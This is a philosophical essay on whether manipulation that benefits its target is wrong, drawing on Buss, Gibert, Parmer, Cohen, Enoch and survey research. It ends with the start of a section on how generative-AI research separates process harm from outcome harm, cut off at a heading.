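If the adviser owes it to Maya not to manipulate her, whatever the results, the obvious explanation is her autonomy. Sarah Buss argued against this explanation in 2005. She accepts that people sometimes have an obligation not to manipulate or deceive one another, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks this obligation has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Sophie Gibert and Shlomo Cohen also doubt that damage to autonomy explains the wrong, and neither concludes that a good result settles whether the person was wronged.

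### The target still chooses

Buss first argues that the target of manipulation still makes her own choice and so keeps her autonomy. She then responds to those who say that an autonomous person would have reason to reject manipulation. She argues that manipulation and deception are everywhere in human relationships and often do good. Someone who hopes to fall in love, for instance, has reason to put up with a suitor's small pretences and perhaps even to want them.

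One reply to the first argument uses a broader notion of autonomy, on which a false belief can reduce a person's autonomy by making her less able to reach the ends she has chosen, even if it leaves her values and powers of reasoning intact. This fits the case of a fraud victim who reasons carefully from a fake prospectus and loses her savings, but it fits Maya's case poorly, because the invented figure helped her reach her ends.

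A defender of the reply can say that reaching one's ends is different from having the power to reach them. A traveller with a false map may arrive at the right town by luck, but the map still leaves her less able to find her way. Maya might rely on the false figure again, for instance by cutting her contribution if she hears that her colleagues have cut theirs. This loss is small, and the adviser could repair it by sending her the correct figure a week after she signs the form. Most people who object to the lie would think he had still wronged her.

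The same broader notion of autonomy is supposed to cover pressure that falls short of coercion. But the nagging gives Maya no false beliefs, so the loss of autonomy must come from the pressure itself. Someone can define autonomy so that any such pressure reduces it, but Buss could fairly ask for a reason to adopt this definition beyond wanting to explain what is wrong with nagging.

The reply to the second argument is that the kinds of manipulation an autonomous person would accept, such as those in courtship, are not wrongful. This is plausible, since most people would tolerate a suitor's small pretences but not a financial adviser's lies. But it doesn't explain why they would reject the lies. If Maya rejects them because she expects to lose money, her objection is to the result and doesn't apply when she gains. If she rejects them because the decision is hers, she is appealing to a right.

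Manipulation can also increase a person's autonomy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and improves her ability to reflect critically on herself. A defender of the autonomy explanation can say that the teacher briefly reduces the student's autonomy but increases it overall, so his act is pro tanto wrong but justified. Maya's larger pension will likewise give her more choices in her seventies, so anyone who adds up autonomy over a whole life has to count part of her gain in the adviser's favour. Someone who thinks it is wrong to damage a person's autonomy even to increase it can avoid this, but still has to show, against Buss, that the adviser damaged Maya's autonomy at all.

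If Buss is right, Maya has no complaint that the adviser took away her autonomy. She may have some other complaint, because Buss leaves room for obligations that rest on something other than autonomy. Buss's first argument does not depend on Maya's gain and would apply equally if the adviser had led her to choose a ruinous rate.

### Rights that manipulators infringe

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), Gibert argues against the Reasoning View and proposes a different basis for the wrong. On the Reasoning View, manipulation is wrong, when it is, because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning. Most philosophers who hold this view think the wrong is "basic", meaning that they can explain it without mentioning any other wrong. Gibert thinks these philosophers mistakenly accept that manipulation is wrong when and because it prevents the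 target from acting autonomously.

W. Jared Parmer sets out Gibert's cases and replies to them in an unpublished manuscript, *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024). The view Gibert opposes has two versions. On the first, manipulation is wrong because it influences reasoning non-rationally. She objects that nobody has given a compelling account of the difference between rational and non-rational influence, and that this version implies that far too many ordinary influences are wrong. Parmer agrees. On the second, manipulation is wrong because it makes the target's reasoning worse. Gibert responds with cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse and, she thinks, does nothing wrong.

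A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness, hoping to win over the jury. A negotiator plays on her counterpart's ego. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he takes risks and plays badly. A chess player picks her teeth to distract her opponent. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties, because he will pay more for a sweater after seeing the price of a suit.

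Gibert chose cases in which the influencer does no substantial harm and infringes no right that people ordinarily recognise. She thinks nothing counts against the tactics in these cases. If she is right, making someone reason worse is not enough to make manipulation wrong. The saleswoman is the least convincing example because her customer pays more than he otherwise would, and people may disapprove of her for that reason. The chess player is a better example because her opponent risks only a game.

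On Gibert's own account, the Reductive View, manipulation is wrong if, only if and because the manipulator influences the target's practical reasoning, without providing additional reasons, in a way that infringes at least one of the target's rights against interference. She describes the wrong as "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights".

People sometimes call rights against interference "autonomy rights". Gibert's introduction, which Soziopolis reprints in *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), distinguishes them from rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. Gibert leaves open whether rights against interference rest on a person's capacity for autonomous action. She can therefore agree with Buss that Maya chose 8% autonomously and still hold that the adviser infringed Maya's rights.

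She can also condemn him even though Maya gained, because people often infringe rights without doing harm. Suppose a neighbour enters Maya's house without permission while she is away and mends a dripping tap. He may have saved her kitchen from flooding, but he still had no right to be there. If Maya has a right that her adviser not lie to her about her pension, he infringes it in the same way by giving her the invented figure. The infringement is a pro tanto wrong, and Maya's gain doesn't outweigh it, since the adviser had an honest alternative.

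The adviser's nagging is harder to classify. His late-night calls give Maya a new reason to pay 8%, so they aren't wrongful manipulation on a literal reading of "without providing additional reasons". Presumably Gibert adds those words to exclude arguments and threats, which also supply reasons. The adviser may still wrong Maya by calling her at midnight after she has asked him to stop. On Gibert's view, it doesn't matter much whether we call this manipulation, because the label doesn't explain the wrong.

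The guilt is harder to explain, because people don't usually claim a right not to feel more guilt than they deserve. Gibert's best answer is probably that an adviser who privately thinks Maya has been a good mother misleads her when he implies otherwise. That would not cover an adviser who says only true things about her children's prospects but says them in whatever way will hurt most. If she has no right against this, the Reductive View implies that his manipulation doesn't wrong her.

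Gibert's view also allows some beneficial manipulation to be entirely innocent. Suppose the adviser truthfully mentions a client who pays 15%, only so that 8% will sound modest. This is the saleswoman's trick with the suits, and Gibert would presumably say that nothing counts against it, whether or not Maya gains, because it infringes none of her rights.

### Whether manipulation is wrong by default

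The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two challenges to the Reductive View. Gibert has to show that every clearly wrongful case of manipulation infringes some right. She also has to rely on rights that there is independent reason to accept, to avoid inventing them as she needs them. The encyclopedia also refers readers to Massimo Renzo's 2025 critical discussion of Gibert.

Gibert discusses a case that illustrates both challenges. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested and go out with Molly instead. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer thinks this is ad hoc, because Gibert offers no general theory of rights against interference that would establish whether people have such a right. He adds that any theory she gave would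 have to forbid misleading people while permitting manipulating them, which he thinks would be enormously difficult to defend.

The second complaint seems overstated. Many people who have never thought about manipulation believe it is wrong to mislead others, and the difference between misleading Tom about Sue and distracting a chess player is reasonably clear. The complaint is stronger against a right not to feel undue guilt, which people would have little reason to recognise unless they already objected to guilt trips.

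Parmer's main objection is that Gibert addresses the wrong question. He thinks the important question is whether manipulation is wrong by default, meaning that an act can be wrong simply because it is manipulation. Being wrong by default is close to being prima facie wrong. Other reasons may outweigh what counts against the act, or an exemption may cancel it.

Parmer uses two theories to show that whether manipulation is wrong by default and whether its wrong is basic are separate questions. On the first, every manipulator fails to respect the target as an equal. Manipulation would then be wrong by default, but its wrong would not be basic, because the explanation relies on respect, which is already a moral idea. On the second, manipulation is wrong only when it causes more pain than pleasure. Its wrong would then be basic, but manipulation would not be wrong by default. Gibert's cases threaten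 only the first theory, so Parmer concludes that they bear on whether manipulation is wrong by default, not on whether its wrong is basic.

If Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong by default, Maya's complaint that the adviser manipulated her has to be restated as a different complaint, such as that he lied, or else it fails. Parmer thinks complaints about manipulation as such are so common that Gibert has to explain why so many people make this mistake.

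She might reply that there is no mistake. A footballer who was tripped or had his shirt pulled is right to say he was fouled, and "manipulation" could likewise be a general word for several more specific wrongs. But a foul is by definition a breach of the rules, whereas Gibert thinks much manipulation breaks no moral rule. For her, "he manipulated me" resembles "he made contact with me", which is a complaint only if the contact was forbidden. So Parmer's demand is reasonable, although people could use the word to hint at a more specific wrong without being confused about it.

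Parmer also doubts that Gibert's view can avoid the long dispute about what manipulation is, an advantage Gibert claims for it. People argue about rights at least as much as about definitions. And if some essential feature of manipulation wrongs its target, there would be good reason to recognise a right against manipulation. So nobody can complete the list of rights against interference without asking what manipulation is.

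### Courts, bargaining and games

Parmer thinks Gibert's intuitions about her cases are less secure than she suggests. Some writers on negotiation hold that the parties should look for agreements that suit them both, and shouldn't bluff or mislead each other. One of them, Jonathan Cohen, discusses negotiators who do someone a small favour so that he feels indebted when they start bargaining over larger matters. Lawyers dispute how far an advocate may go for a client. American judges can exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead the jury, and the American Bar Association requires lawyers to be candid with the court. American football penalises unsportsmanlike conduct, and rugby players can be penalised for faking an injury.

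Some of these examples support Parmer better than others. As he admits, debates in professional ethics mostly concern deception, which Gibert can condemn by appealing to a right not to be misled. Faking an injury is also deception. Taunting is better evidence for him, because people call it bad sportsmanship even when it misleads no one. The disputes show that not everyone shares Gibert's intuition, but they don't show that she is wrong about the witness or the chess player.

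In his second reply, Parmer grants that the tactics are permissible. Knocking someone out is wrong by default, but a boxer may do it because he and his opponent have both entered a practice that allows it. The same could be true of taunting in basketball. He thinks conventions of this kind can exempt people if the practice brings some shared good. For games, that good is the pleasure and artistry they make possible. For courts, Parmer describes, without endorsing, the argument that if lawyers had to disclose evidence that damages their own side, they would investigate less, and trials would rest on less evidence overall.

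Gibert objects that the scope of such permissions would be suspiciously convenient. A negotiator may play on her counterpart's ego, but it would be wrong for her to dredge up sensitive facts about him to make him too ashamed to bargain well. If he gave up his right not to have his reasoning made worse when he sat down to negotiate, both tactics should be permissible. Parmer answers that the counterpart gave up only the complaint of manipulation and can still complain that she violated his privacy.

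Gibert also describes a police negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. She says nobody owes him an apology afterwards, which suggests the negotiator did him no wrong that needed a justification. Parmer points out that nobody owes him an apology for arresting him either, although locking people up is plainly wrong by default. He forfeited his rights against both manipulation and arrest by taking hostages. This answers Gibert's argument, but the missing apology fits her view equally well.

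The negotiations and games may therefore not settle whether Gibert or Parmer's conventionalist is right. Gibert thinks the negotiator had no right against manipulation, while the conventionalist thinks he had one and gave it up. On either view, he can complain about the invasion of his privacy but not about the appeal to his ego. The better test is a case outside competition, where nobody has given up a right, such as the adviser who says only true things about Maya's children in the most hurtful way he can find. He needs a justification if manipulation is wrong by default, but not if Gibert is right and no other right protects Maya. Many people resent guilt trips even from relatives who mean well and turn out to be right, which is some evidence for Parmer's side.

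If Parmer is right, Maya's gain does not exempt the adviser. A hostage taker forfeits his rights by what he does, and a boxer accepts the rules of boxing, but Maya does nothing comparable merely by becoming better off. Her gain could at most outweigh the wrong. But Parmer does not say which feature of manipulation makes it wrong by default, so the process objection remains possible but still lacks a premise.

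Patricia Greenspan suggests that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the manipulator and his target. This explains the difference between opponents and advisers more directly, because the terms vary between relationships. A chess player doesn't expect her opponent to help her think, whereas a client pays her adviser to do so. If Maya has told a friend to pester her until she signs the form, the friend may do what the adviser may not. On this view, the adviser breaks the terms on which Maya consulted him, even if her pension does well.

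Marcia Baron looks instead at the manipulator's character. She treats manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in influencing others, whether in the extent, the means or the ends. The opposite vice is holding back too much, as when someone lets a drunk friend drive home. A kind adviser can have the vice of excess, because it doesn't require selfishness. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop also goes too far, without manipulating anyone. Baron's account may therefore explain part of what is wrong with the adviser without explaining what is wrong with manipulation in particular.

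### Manipulation that eases social life

Gibert denies that manipulation itself makes an act wrong. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He thinks people believe otherwise because they have the most extreme examples in mind. To show how common manipulation is, he describes an ordinary morning. A man sets his alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry himself out of bed. He brushes his teeth with toothpaste that contains a white substance whose only purpose is to suggest cleanliness. When his daughter refuses to get dressed, he tells her that she will be truly grown up if she can dress faster than he can. He is now late for a meeting, and because his colleague is quick to feel slighted, he sends her a somewhat dramatic account of the delay. On the stairs he gives his grouchy landlord a big smile.

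Cohen thinks no definition could cover all of these and exclude everything else. On his account "manipulation" is a cluster concept, which people apply to an act according to how closely it resembles the clearest examples. What the clearest examples share is the likeness to operating a mechanism, and several features make that comparison more apt:

- The influencer intends to affect the person in this mechanical way.
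- He gets into her head.
- He exploits her psychological vulnerabilities.
- He isn't open about what he is doing.
- He has effects on her that she doesn't want.
- He departs from what people would expect in the situation.

No combination of these features is both necessary and sufficient, and most come in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence. This explains why Cohen can include smiling at a landlord in his list but say that smiling at a clerk is normally not manipulation. The man smiles to keep the landlord on his side, whereas the customer smiles at the clerk to be polite.

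A benefit to the target matters here in a way that it doesn't for Buss or Gibert, because unwanted effects are one of the features. An influence that leads someone where she wants to go is therefore, other things being equal, a slightly less clear example of manipulation. Inventing the figure is still a clear case because it has most of the other features. Maya's adviser plays on her wish to keep up with her colleagues, hides what he is doing, and behaves in a way nobody expects of a financial adviser. The honest projection has almost none of these features.

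Cohen's positive case, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, is that manipulation often works as a "social lubricant", enabling cooperation, lowering psychological barriers and helping people understand one another where rational persuasion would fail or make matters worse. The man's dramatic text message does this. A plain account of the delay might have left his colleague feeling insulted, and argument would not easily have changed that. In *On Manipulation in Politics*, Cohen (2025) extends the point to democratic government, arguing that some manipulation has a legitimate place in mobilising citizens, encouraging participation, negotiating, ruling and keeping a state stable. He also thinks politicians sometimes need it to get people to take in information at all, so that rational persuasion can begin.

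He concludes from this that it is implausible to regard manipulation as bad in itself. That inference is questionable, because manipulation could be like a surgical incision, always somewhat bad but often worth it. Surgery is indispensable to human welfare and requires cutting people open, but a surgeon who could get the same result without an incision would have a good reason to do so. Similarly, the man on his way to work would arguably have done better to send a truthful message if his colleague would have taken it well.

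Cohen's separate argument, that no wrong-making feature appears in every case of manipulation, is stronger because it would leave no wrong to outweigh. But it depends on how widely he applies the word "manipulation". A critic can reserve the word for influence that people have some reason to object to, and so deny that the smile is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that a morally neutral use is coherent and may suit scientific work, but says that people ordinarily use the word partly to criticise.

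Cohen's view implies that whether manipulation wrongs a person it benefits depends on what the influencer did, and that neither the label "manipulation" nor the benefit settles the question. Suppose Maya is so embarrassed about her savings that she can't look at the projection, and the adviser puts her at ease with a joke about his own muddled finances. He means it to work on her feelings and doesn't explain why he is telling it. On Cohen's account this may be mild manipulation, but it is hard to find anything wrong with it, because she feels better, reads the projection and makes up her mind from the figures. If he instead gets past her reluctance by inventing a statistic, she reasons from something false.

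## Whether manipulation that benefits its target exists, and whether it is wrong

Suppose the adviser's joke about his own muddled finances works, and Maya goes on to choose a better pension. Cohen can call this manipulation that did her good and find nothing wrong with it. Someone else might say that a friendly joke isn't manipulation, or that it is a small liberty which its good effect excuses. There are four possible answers to the general question of what to say about influence of this kind:

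1. It is not manipulation.
2. It is manipulation, but nothing counts against it.
3. It is pro tanto wrong, but the benefit or something else can justify it.
4. It is wrong on balance, despite the benefit.

The first answer follows from definitions that require manipulation to go against the target in some way, as Barnhill's does on one reading. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed such a test in 1980, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under this test, influence is manipulative if it is both deceptive and contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning roughly what they presumably want. The adviser's invented figure is deceptive. He manipulated Maya if her putative will is to go on paying 3%, but not if it is to have the pension that her goals require. Either way, she can still complain that he lied to her about her pension, so the first answer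 settles less than it seems to.

On the plain harm view, manipulation is not wrong if it leaves the target no worse off. Gibert holds that it is not wrong when it infringes no right, and Cohen says the same of much everyday manipulation. Noggle's 1996 account and Renzo's both suggest that manipulation is disrespectful even when the target gains, and so wrong in one respect, although other reasons may outweigh this. Only someone who thinks manipulation is absolutely wrong has to conclude that it is wrong overall in every case.

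In Maya's case, people who favour the third answer also reach the fourth, because the honest projection would have worked and so nothing justifies the lie. Better test cases are ones where honest persuasion has failed or the influence does not aim at a decision.

### The teacher and the student

For example, suppose a teacher manipulates a student into taking his class, which sharpens her judgment and widens her options. He explains the advantages, but she still prefers an easier class, so he falsely tells her that all her friends have signed up for his.

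Defenders of the autonomy explanation weigh the student's small loss of autonomy against a larger gain, but the two are of different kinds. She loses control over this decision and gains abilities and options for later ones. To compare them, we need to know how much control over this decision is worth in future options, which is close to the original question of how far a teacher may go for a student's good.

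The teacher's method also matters. The encyclopedia lists making someone doubt her own judgment, so that she will rely on the manipulator's, as a typical manipulative tactic. If the teacher does this, he weakens her ability to judge for herself, which the class would strengthen. The lie about her friends does less of this damage.

The school could instead make the class compulsory. This would leave the student with less choice than the teacher's lie does, but many people would find it easier to defend because she would know who had decided and why, and could argue with them. So the objection to the lie can't simply be that it reduces her choices. The lie is probably wrong on balance, even if she later thanks him for it, because he could let her try the class for a week instead, and missing one class is rarely a disaster.

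### Tonya's decision to leave

Irving's manipulation is easier to defend when it gets Tonya to stick to her decision to leave an abusive partner, because more is at stake and she chose the goal herself. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy could conclude that he does nothing wrong, but they would then struggle to explain why helping her honestly would have been better.

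The autonomy explanation can account for this, as it does with the teacher, by setting a short-term loss against a long-term gain. Let A be the autonomy Tonya loses on the evening when Irving manipulates her, and let F be the additional autonomy she will have in later years if she stays away. Suppose that honest persuasion would keep her away with probability p and manipulation with probability q. If she loses A whether or not the manipulation works, manipulating her has the better expected result only if:

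(q − p) × F > A

If F is ten times A, the calculation favours manipulation only when its chance of working exceeds honesty's by more than ten percentage points. Irving should be honest if honesty has a 75% chance of working and manipulation has an 80% chance. If Tonya has already heard all his reasons, and honesty now has a 10% chance and manipulation a 60% chance, the calculation favours manipulation. This assumes that he gets only one attempt. If he can try honesty first without losing the chance to manipulate her later, he should.

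Some kinds of manipulation also reduce F. According to the encyclopedia, gaslighting may leave a person more vulnerable to further manipulation. If Irving keeps Tonya away from her partner by convincing her that she can't trust her own feelings, the partner may find it easier to win her back next month.

Irving also has honest methods besides argument. He can remind her of the night she decided to leave, or sit with her until the urge passes. Reminding her will frighten her, but the fear fits her situation, so the reminder is not manipulation on Noggle's 1996 account. Real cases where no honest method would work are probably rarer than philosophical examples suggest.

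Whether Tonya loses any autonomy that evening is also disputable. Suppose Irving tells her, falsely, that her partner has already moved someone else in. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither false beliefs nor ignorance compromises a person's autonomy with respect to her decisions. If he is right, A is zero, and anyone who still thinks honesty would have been better needs another explanation, such as Tonya's right not to be misled.

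The third answer fits this case best. It explains why Irving should try honest methods first and why he may lie if they fail. It also explains why he should tell Tonya the truth once she is safe, since he has done something to her that needs explaining.

### Making someone feel better

People also manipulate each other's moods without trying to change any decision. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a conference paper about what it calls paternalistic manipulation, takes its main example from the French film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly tries to make other people happy. She engineers a love affair and convinces a widow that the husband who had abandoned her wanted to reconcile before he died. The paper claims that this is misguided or even wrong, although Amélie means well and mostly succeeds.

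Its explanation begins with the "veto power view" of what is good for a person, on which love, knowledge and pleasure are good for someone only if she is willing to have them. If she is not open to romance at the moment, a love affair that a busybody arranges does her no good, however blissful it is. She can also veto the way a good thing comes to her. If she is looking for love but does not want her friends to seat her next to a suitable stranger at dinner, their matchmaking does not benefit her either.

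On this view, manipulation cannot benefit an unwilling target, which sets the view apart from all four answers. The paper allows for emergencies such as depression, in which a person's interests may have shrunk so far that overriding them is worthwhile.

One argument for the view compares the people Amélie manipulates to someone who receives a stolen gift. Frank steals a pair of sapphire earrings and gives them to Jane, who likes them. Frank has acted wrongly, but Jane benefits and has no complaint of her own. If the people Amélie manipulates really benefited, they would be in Jane's position and would have no complaint either. Since they do seem to have a complaint, they can't have benefited.

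The comparison between Frank and Amélie is weak, because Frank wrongs the owner of the earrings, while Amélie wrongs the people she is trying to help. The neighbour who enters Maya's house to mend a tap also wrongs and benefits the same person. The paper's answer is that we don't usually think someone has standing to bring a claim unless another person has damaged her interests. But trespass is an exception, since English law lets a landowner sue a trespasser who has done no damage.

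The veto power view is also hard to believe when the benefit is large. It implies that if Tonya was unwilling to have Irving trick her, her safety from a violent partner does her no good. It is more plausible that she benefits and that Irving wrongs her by tricking her. The view is more convincing about the widow. If she would rather know the truth about her marriage, the comfort she takes from a false story is arguably worth little to her.

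The paper's second, more promising explanation is that manipulative people treat others as playthings. A husband who lights candles for his wife, or someone who jokes to cheer up a friend, relies on the other person's openness to being moved and pays attention to whether they are still open to it. Amélie arranges people's lives without any such exchange. This explains why cheering someone up is normally harmless, and it doesn't require denying that the widow feels better.

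The process objection, as it applies to Maya, doesn't fit the widow well, because the widow isn't making a decision that Amélie could distort. The widow can still object that Amélie has taken charge of what she believes about her own marriage. Taking charge of her beliefs in this way is at least pro tanto wrong, and Amélie could have kept her company instead.

### Defaults and framing effects

It is disputed whether nudges that work through defaults, framing effects and similar mechanisms involve any manipulation that needs justifying. Many other nudges are plainly innocent, since Sunstein counts even a GPS device as a nudge in *Do People Like Nudges?* (2016).

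Critics say that these nudges bypass reasoning, and defenders often reply that this is inevitable. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy argues that both sides are mistaken, because well-designed nudges present reasons to mechanisms designed to respond to reasons of that kind. This is plausible for the employer's default of 8%. A new employee can sensibly take it as a sign of what pension experts recommend. If she does, the default gives her a reason and is not manipulation.

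Levy's claim is less plausible for framing effects. A 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate are the same fact, so the patient's medical reasons are the same whichever figure the surgeon mentions. Levy's defender could say that the surgeon's wording hints at a recommendation, but a surgeon paid per operation could give the same hint. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that nudging is compatible with reasoning well but sees a danger in this, because designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. This worry applies much more to the surgeon paid per operation than to an employer who only wants staff to have enough to live on.

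*The Heteronomy of Choice Architecture* (2015) argues that arranging people's choices does not necessarily undermine their autonomy. The philosopher David Enoch partly agrees. In *How nudging upsets autonomy* (2024), he distinguishes two things that people value under the name of autonomy. Sovereignty is, roughly, having the decision in one's own hands, and non-alienation is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. He thinks that nudging need not violate either, but that it cuts the connection between them.

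Under the 8% default, Maya can change her contribution whenever she likes, and the rate suits her goals. But it suits them because her employer filled in the form well, not because she used her control. Enoch compares this with virtue epistemology, where knowledge is roughly being right through one's own competence. Someone who is right by luck gets no credit for their true belief, and Maya likewise did not achieve the right pension herself.

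This diagnosis explains how something can be missing even when Maya's options and result are no worse. But a 3% default would cut the same connection and leave her poorer. An employer who wanted to preserve the connection could set no default and ask each new employee to write down a rate, though some would write down too little. Enoch accepts that his diagnosis doesn't by itself determine which nudges are wrong.

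For pensions, the benefit seems enough to justify the default, because employees can see the deduction on every payslip and can change it. The surgeon's framing is harder to justify, because his patient probably won't notice it and can't reverse the operation. He could also give her both figures, even if he has to say one first. Some philosophers, including T. M. Wilkinson, argue that nudges can be justified even when they are manipulative, so a defender of nudges does not need to prove that no nudge is manipulative.

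### Asking for it in advance

People sometimes ask others to influence them in ways that would otherwise be objectionable. Audiences pay film-makers to frighten them, and Maya might ask a friend to pester her until she signs a form. Suppose Tonya tells Irving on Monday, "If I start packing to go back, do whatever works." On Friday she starts packing, and he lies to her about her partner. Either he has manipulated her with her permission, or her permission means that he hasn't manipulated her at all.

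Some words for actions, such as "trespass", imply that consent is missing. Enoch quotes the legal scholar Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". Other words, such as "punch", don't imply this, because a boxer who agrees to a fight still gets punched. Manipulation is like a punch if it is defined by what happens in the target's mind, since Irving has deliberately given Tonya a false belief. It is like a trespass on Goodin's test, or for anyone who uses "manipulation" only as a criticism. On Cohen's account, Tonya's request makes the lie a less clear case of manipulation, because the effect is less unwanted and she has more reason to expect it.

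Manipulation seems more like a punch. Tonya could sensibly tell Irving on Saturday, "You manipulated me, and I'm glad you did." Her consent also has limits, as a boxer's does. A boxer doesn't agree to a punch after the bell, and Tonya didn't agree to let Irving turn her against a friend he dislikes. Arguably, she also didn't agree to a lie he had no need to tell.

Her permission also raises a harder problem, because on Friday she may say, "I take it back. Leave me alone." People can normally withdraw consent, so Monday's permission seems to lapse. Irving might reply that she is giving in to a passing urge and would want his help if she were thinking clearly. He is then appealing to hypothetical consent, since she no longer actually consents.

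### Consent she would have given

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends a limited role for this kind of appeal. Doctors who give blood to an unconscious patient may say that she would have consented if she had been awake. Enoch considers two objections. The first is that consent nobody gave is not consent, just as water that would have been there under other circumstances doesn't quench anyone's thirst. The second is that hypothetical consent does no work of its own:

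1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because she has certain reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does not help to justify it.

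Enoch grants the first four steps for the sake of argument but rejects the last. Any of several physical structures might make a material soluble in water, and a biological explanation may need only the fact that it dissolves. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she feared death or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor needs to know only that she would have agreed, hypothetical consent plays some role after all. Enoch replies to the first objection that the answer depends on why actual consent matters in a given case and whether hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose.

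This defence is weaker when it relies on what someone would have agreed to if she had been rational, because that already depends on her reasons. For example, if the teacher claims that a wiser student would have agreed to his trick, he adds little to his claim that the class was good for her.

Irving can make better use of Enoch's argument because of what Enoch says about deep commitments. Enoch compares two hypothetical patients who refuse a life-saving transfusion, a Christian Scientist who refuses on religious grounds and a man who is afraid of needles. He isn't sure whether doctors may override either of them, but he thinks it would be worse to override the Christian Scientist, because her refusal expresses a commitment close to the core of who she is. The other patient may regard his fear as something to overcome. Enoch also thinks that if both received blood while unconscious, hiding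 this afterwards from the patient who fears needles would be much less problematic.

If Tonya wishes she weren't tempted to go back, her temptation resembles the fear of needles, and deceiving her is less bad than deceiving someone who has thought it over and decided to return. But Tonya is awake and refusing. Enoch holds that hypothetical consent can answer the concern about non-alienation but not the one about sovereignty. In the case of sex, he thinks hypothetical consent can't make up for an actual refusal. He also points out that consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible. At most, hypothetical consent seems to make Irving's lie less wrong, and he still needs the danger to Tonya to justify it.

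Hypothetical consent does even less to justify what Maya's adviser did. She would have agreed to pay 8% if she had seen the projection, but it doesn't follow that she would have agreed to his using the invented figure. If she had known enough to judge whether he should use it, she would have known enough to choose 8% without it. Her hypothetical consent therefore covers the result but not the method, which is what the process objection is about.

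### What people think of covert help

Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, tested whether people prefer help that works through conscious thought over help that works without it. They recruited participants online in the United States and Canada and analysed responses from the 2,775 who passed a comprehension check. Each person read one short story about eating, purchasing, exercise, investing or productivity at work that featured either a conscious or a subconscious influence. In the eating story, a company cafeteria either displayed the nutritional content of its food or put unhealthy snacks in less convenient places. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how such a programme would affect their choice between a company that offered it and one that didn't.

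Half of those who read about a subconscious influence rated it as more conscious than subconscious, and 17% of those who read about a conscious influence rated it as more subconscious than conscious. The researchers analyzed the data first without these people and then with everyone. The table gives the p-values for a preference for the conscious version. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups had the same preferences.

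| Story | Only those who saw the influence as described | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | 0.0064 | 0.38 |
| Purchasing | about 0 | 0.004 |
| Exercise | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Investing | about 0 | about 0 |
| Productivity | 0.43 | 0.83 |

The results for purchasing, exercise and investing hold whether or not the excluded participants are counted, but the result for eating disappears when everyone is included. The analysis of everyone is more trustworthy because random assignment makes the two groups comparable, and excluding people based on their later answers can undo this. In the subconscious group, those who remained may have been the more suspicious half.

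In a further test, 155 people compared the two cafeterias directly and favoured the one that displayed information, with an average rating of 5.52 on a scale whose midpoint is 5. In the original eating story, the averages were 6.81 for the conscious version and 6.33 for the subconscious one, so even the hidden influence seems to have made the company more attractive. People who wanted help with their decisions were more favourable to both kinds of programme.

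Felsen and colleagues conclude that where the public is indifferent between overt and covert influence, policymakers may use whichever is more effective. But their study doesn't establish indifference, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. General approval also can't give permission on behalf of an employee who objects.

In 2015 Hagman and colleagues also reported strong majorities in favour of a wide variety of nudges among 952 people in Sweden and the United States. But approval depends on more than the method. *Do Europeans like nudges?* reviews research finding that people approve more readily of nudges to eat well if the nudges come from experts and seem well-intentioned. *American attitudes toward nudges* suggests that Americans may not see nudges as inherently partisan when nobody mentions the policy's aim or the policymaker behind it.

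Another series of studies, presented in the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities talk *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* at Oxford, suggests that ordinary people regard consent as valid if the person is capable of making autonomous decisions, even if she doesn't make this one rationally or authentically. By that standard, a patient's consent to an operation could be valid even if the surgeon's framing swayed her. But the surgeon might still have wronged her, just as Maya's form can be valid even though the adviser lied to get her to sign it.

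Critics of the effect criterion rely on the claim that most people find it implausible that a helpful manipulator could never do anything wrong, and surveys like these can test that claim. The study by Felsen and colleagues is not a clean test, because participants may prefer conscious influence for its results rather than its process. Someone who cares only about her health, for example, might prefer nutritional information because she can also use it in other restaurants. A better experiment would tell participants that both methods lead to the same result, and would include lies and guilt trips as well as cafeteria layouts.

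Even a perfect survey would show only what people believe about right and wrong, and they may be mistaken. A large majority might accept lies from financial advisers in return for better pensions because they had never imagined finding out that they had been lied to. If they still accepted such lies after thinking it through, this would be some evidence against the process objection. It would not answer Maya's complaint if she were in the minority, because she objects that the adviser lied to her without her agreement.

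## How research on generative AI separates process harm from outcome harm

The surveys of nudges asked what people think of covert help. Researchers who test chatbots have the more practical problem of deciding what to look for during a conversation and after it.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) brought the distinction between process harm and outcome harm into research on generative AI with *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Most of the group worked at the AI lab Google DeepMind, but it also included Daniel Susser, who had helped define manipulation as hidden influence.

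### When an output is manipulative

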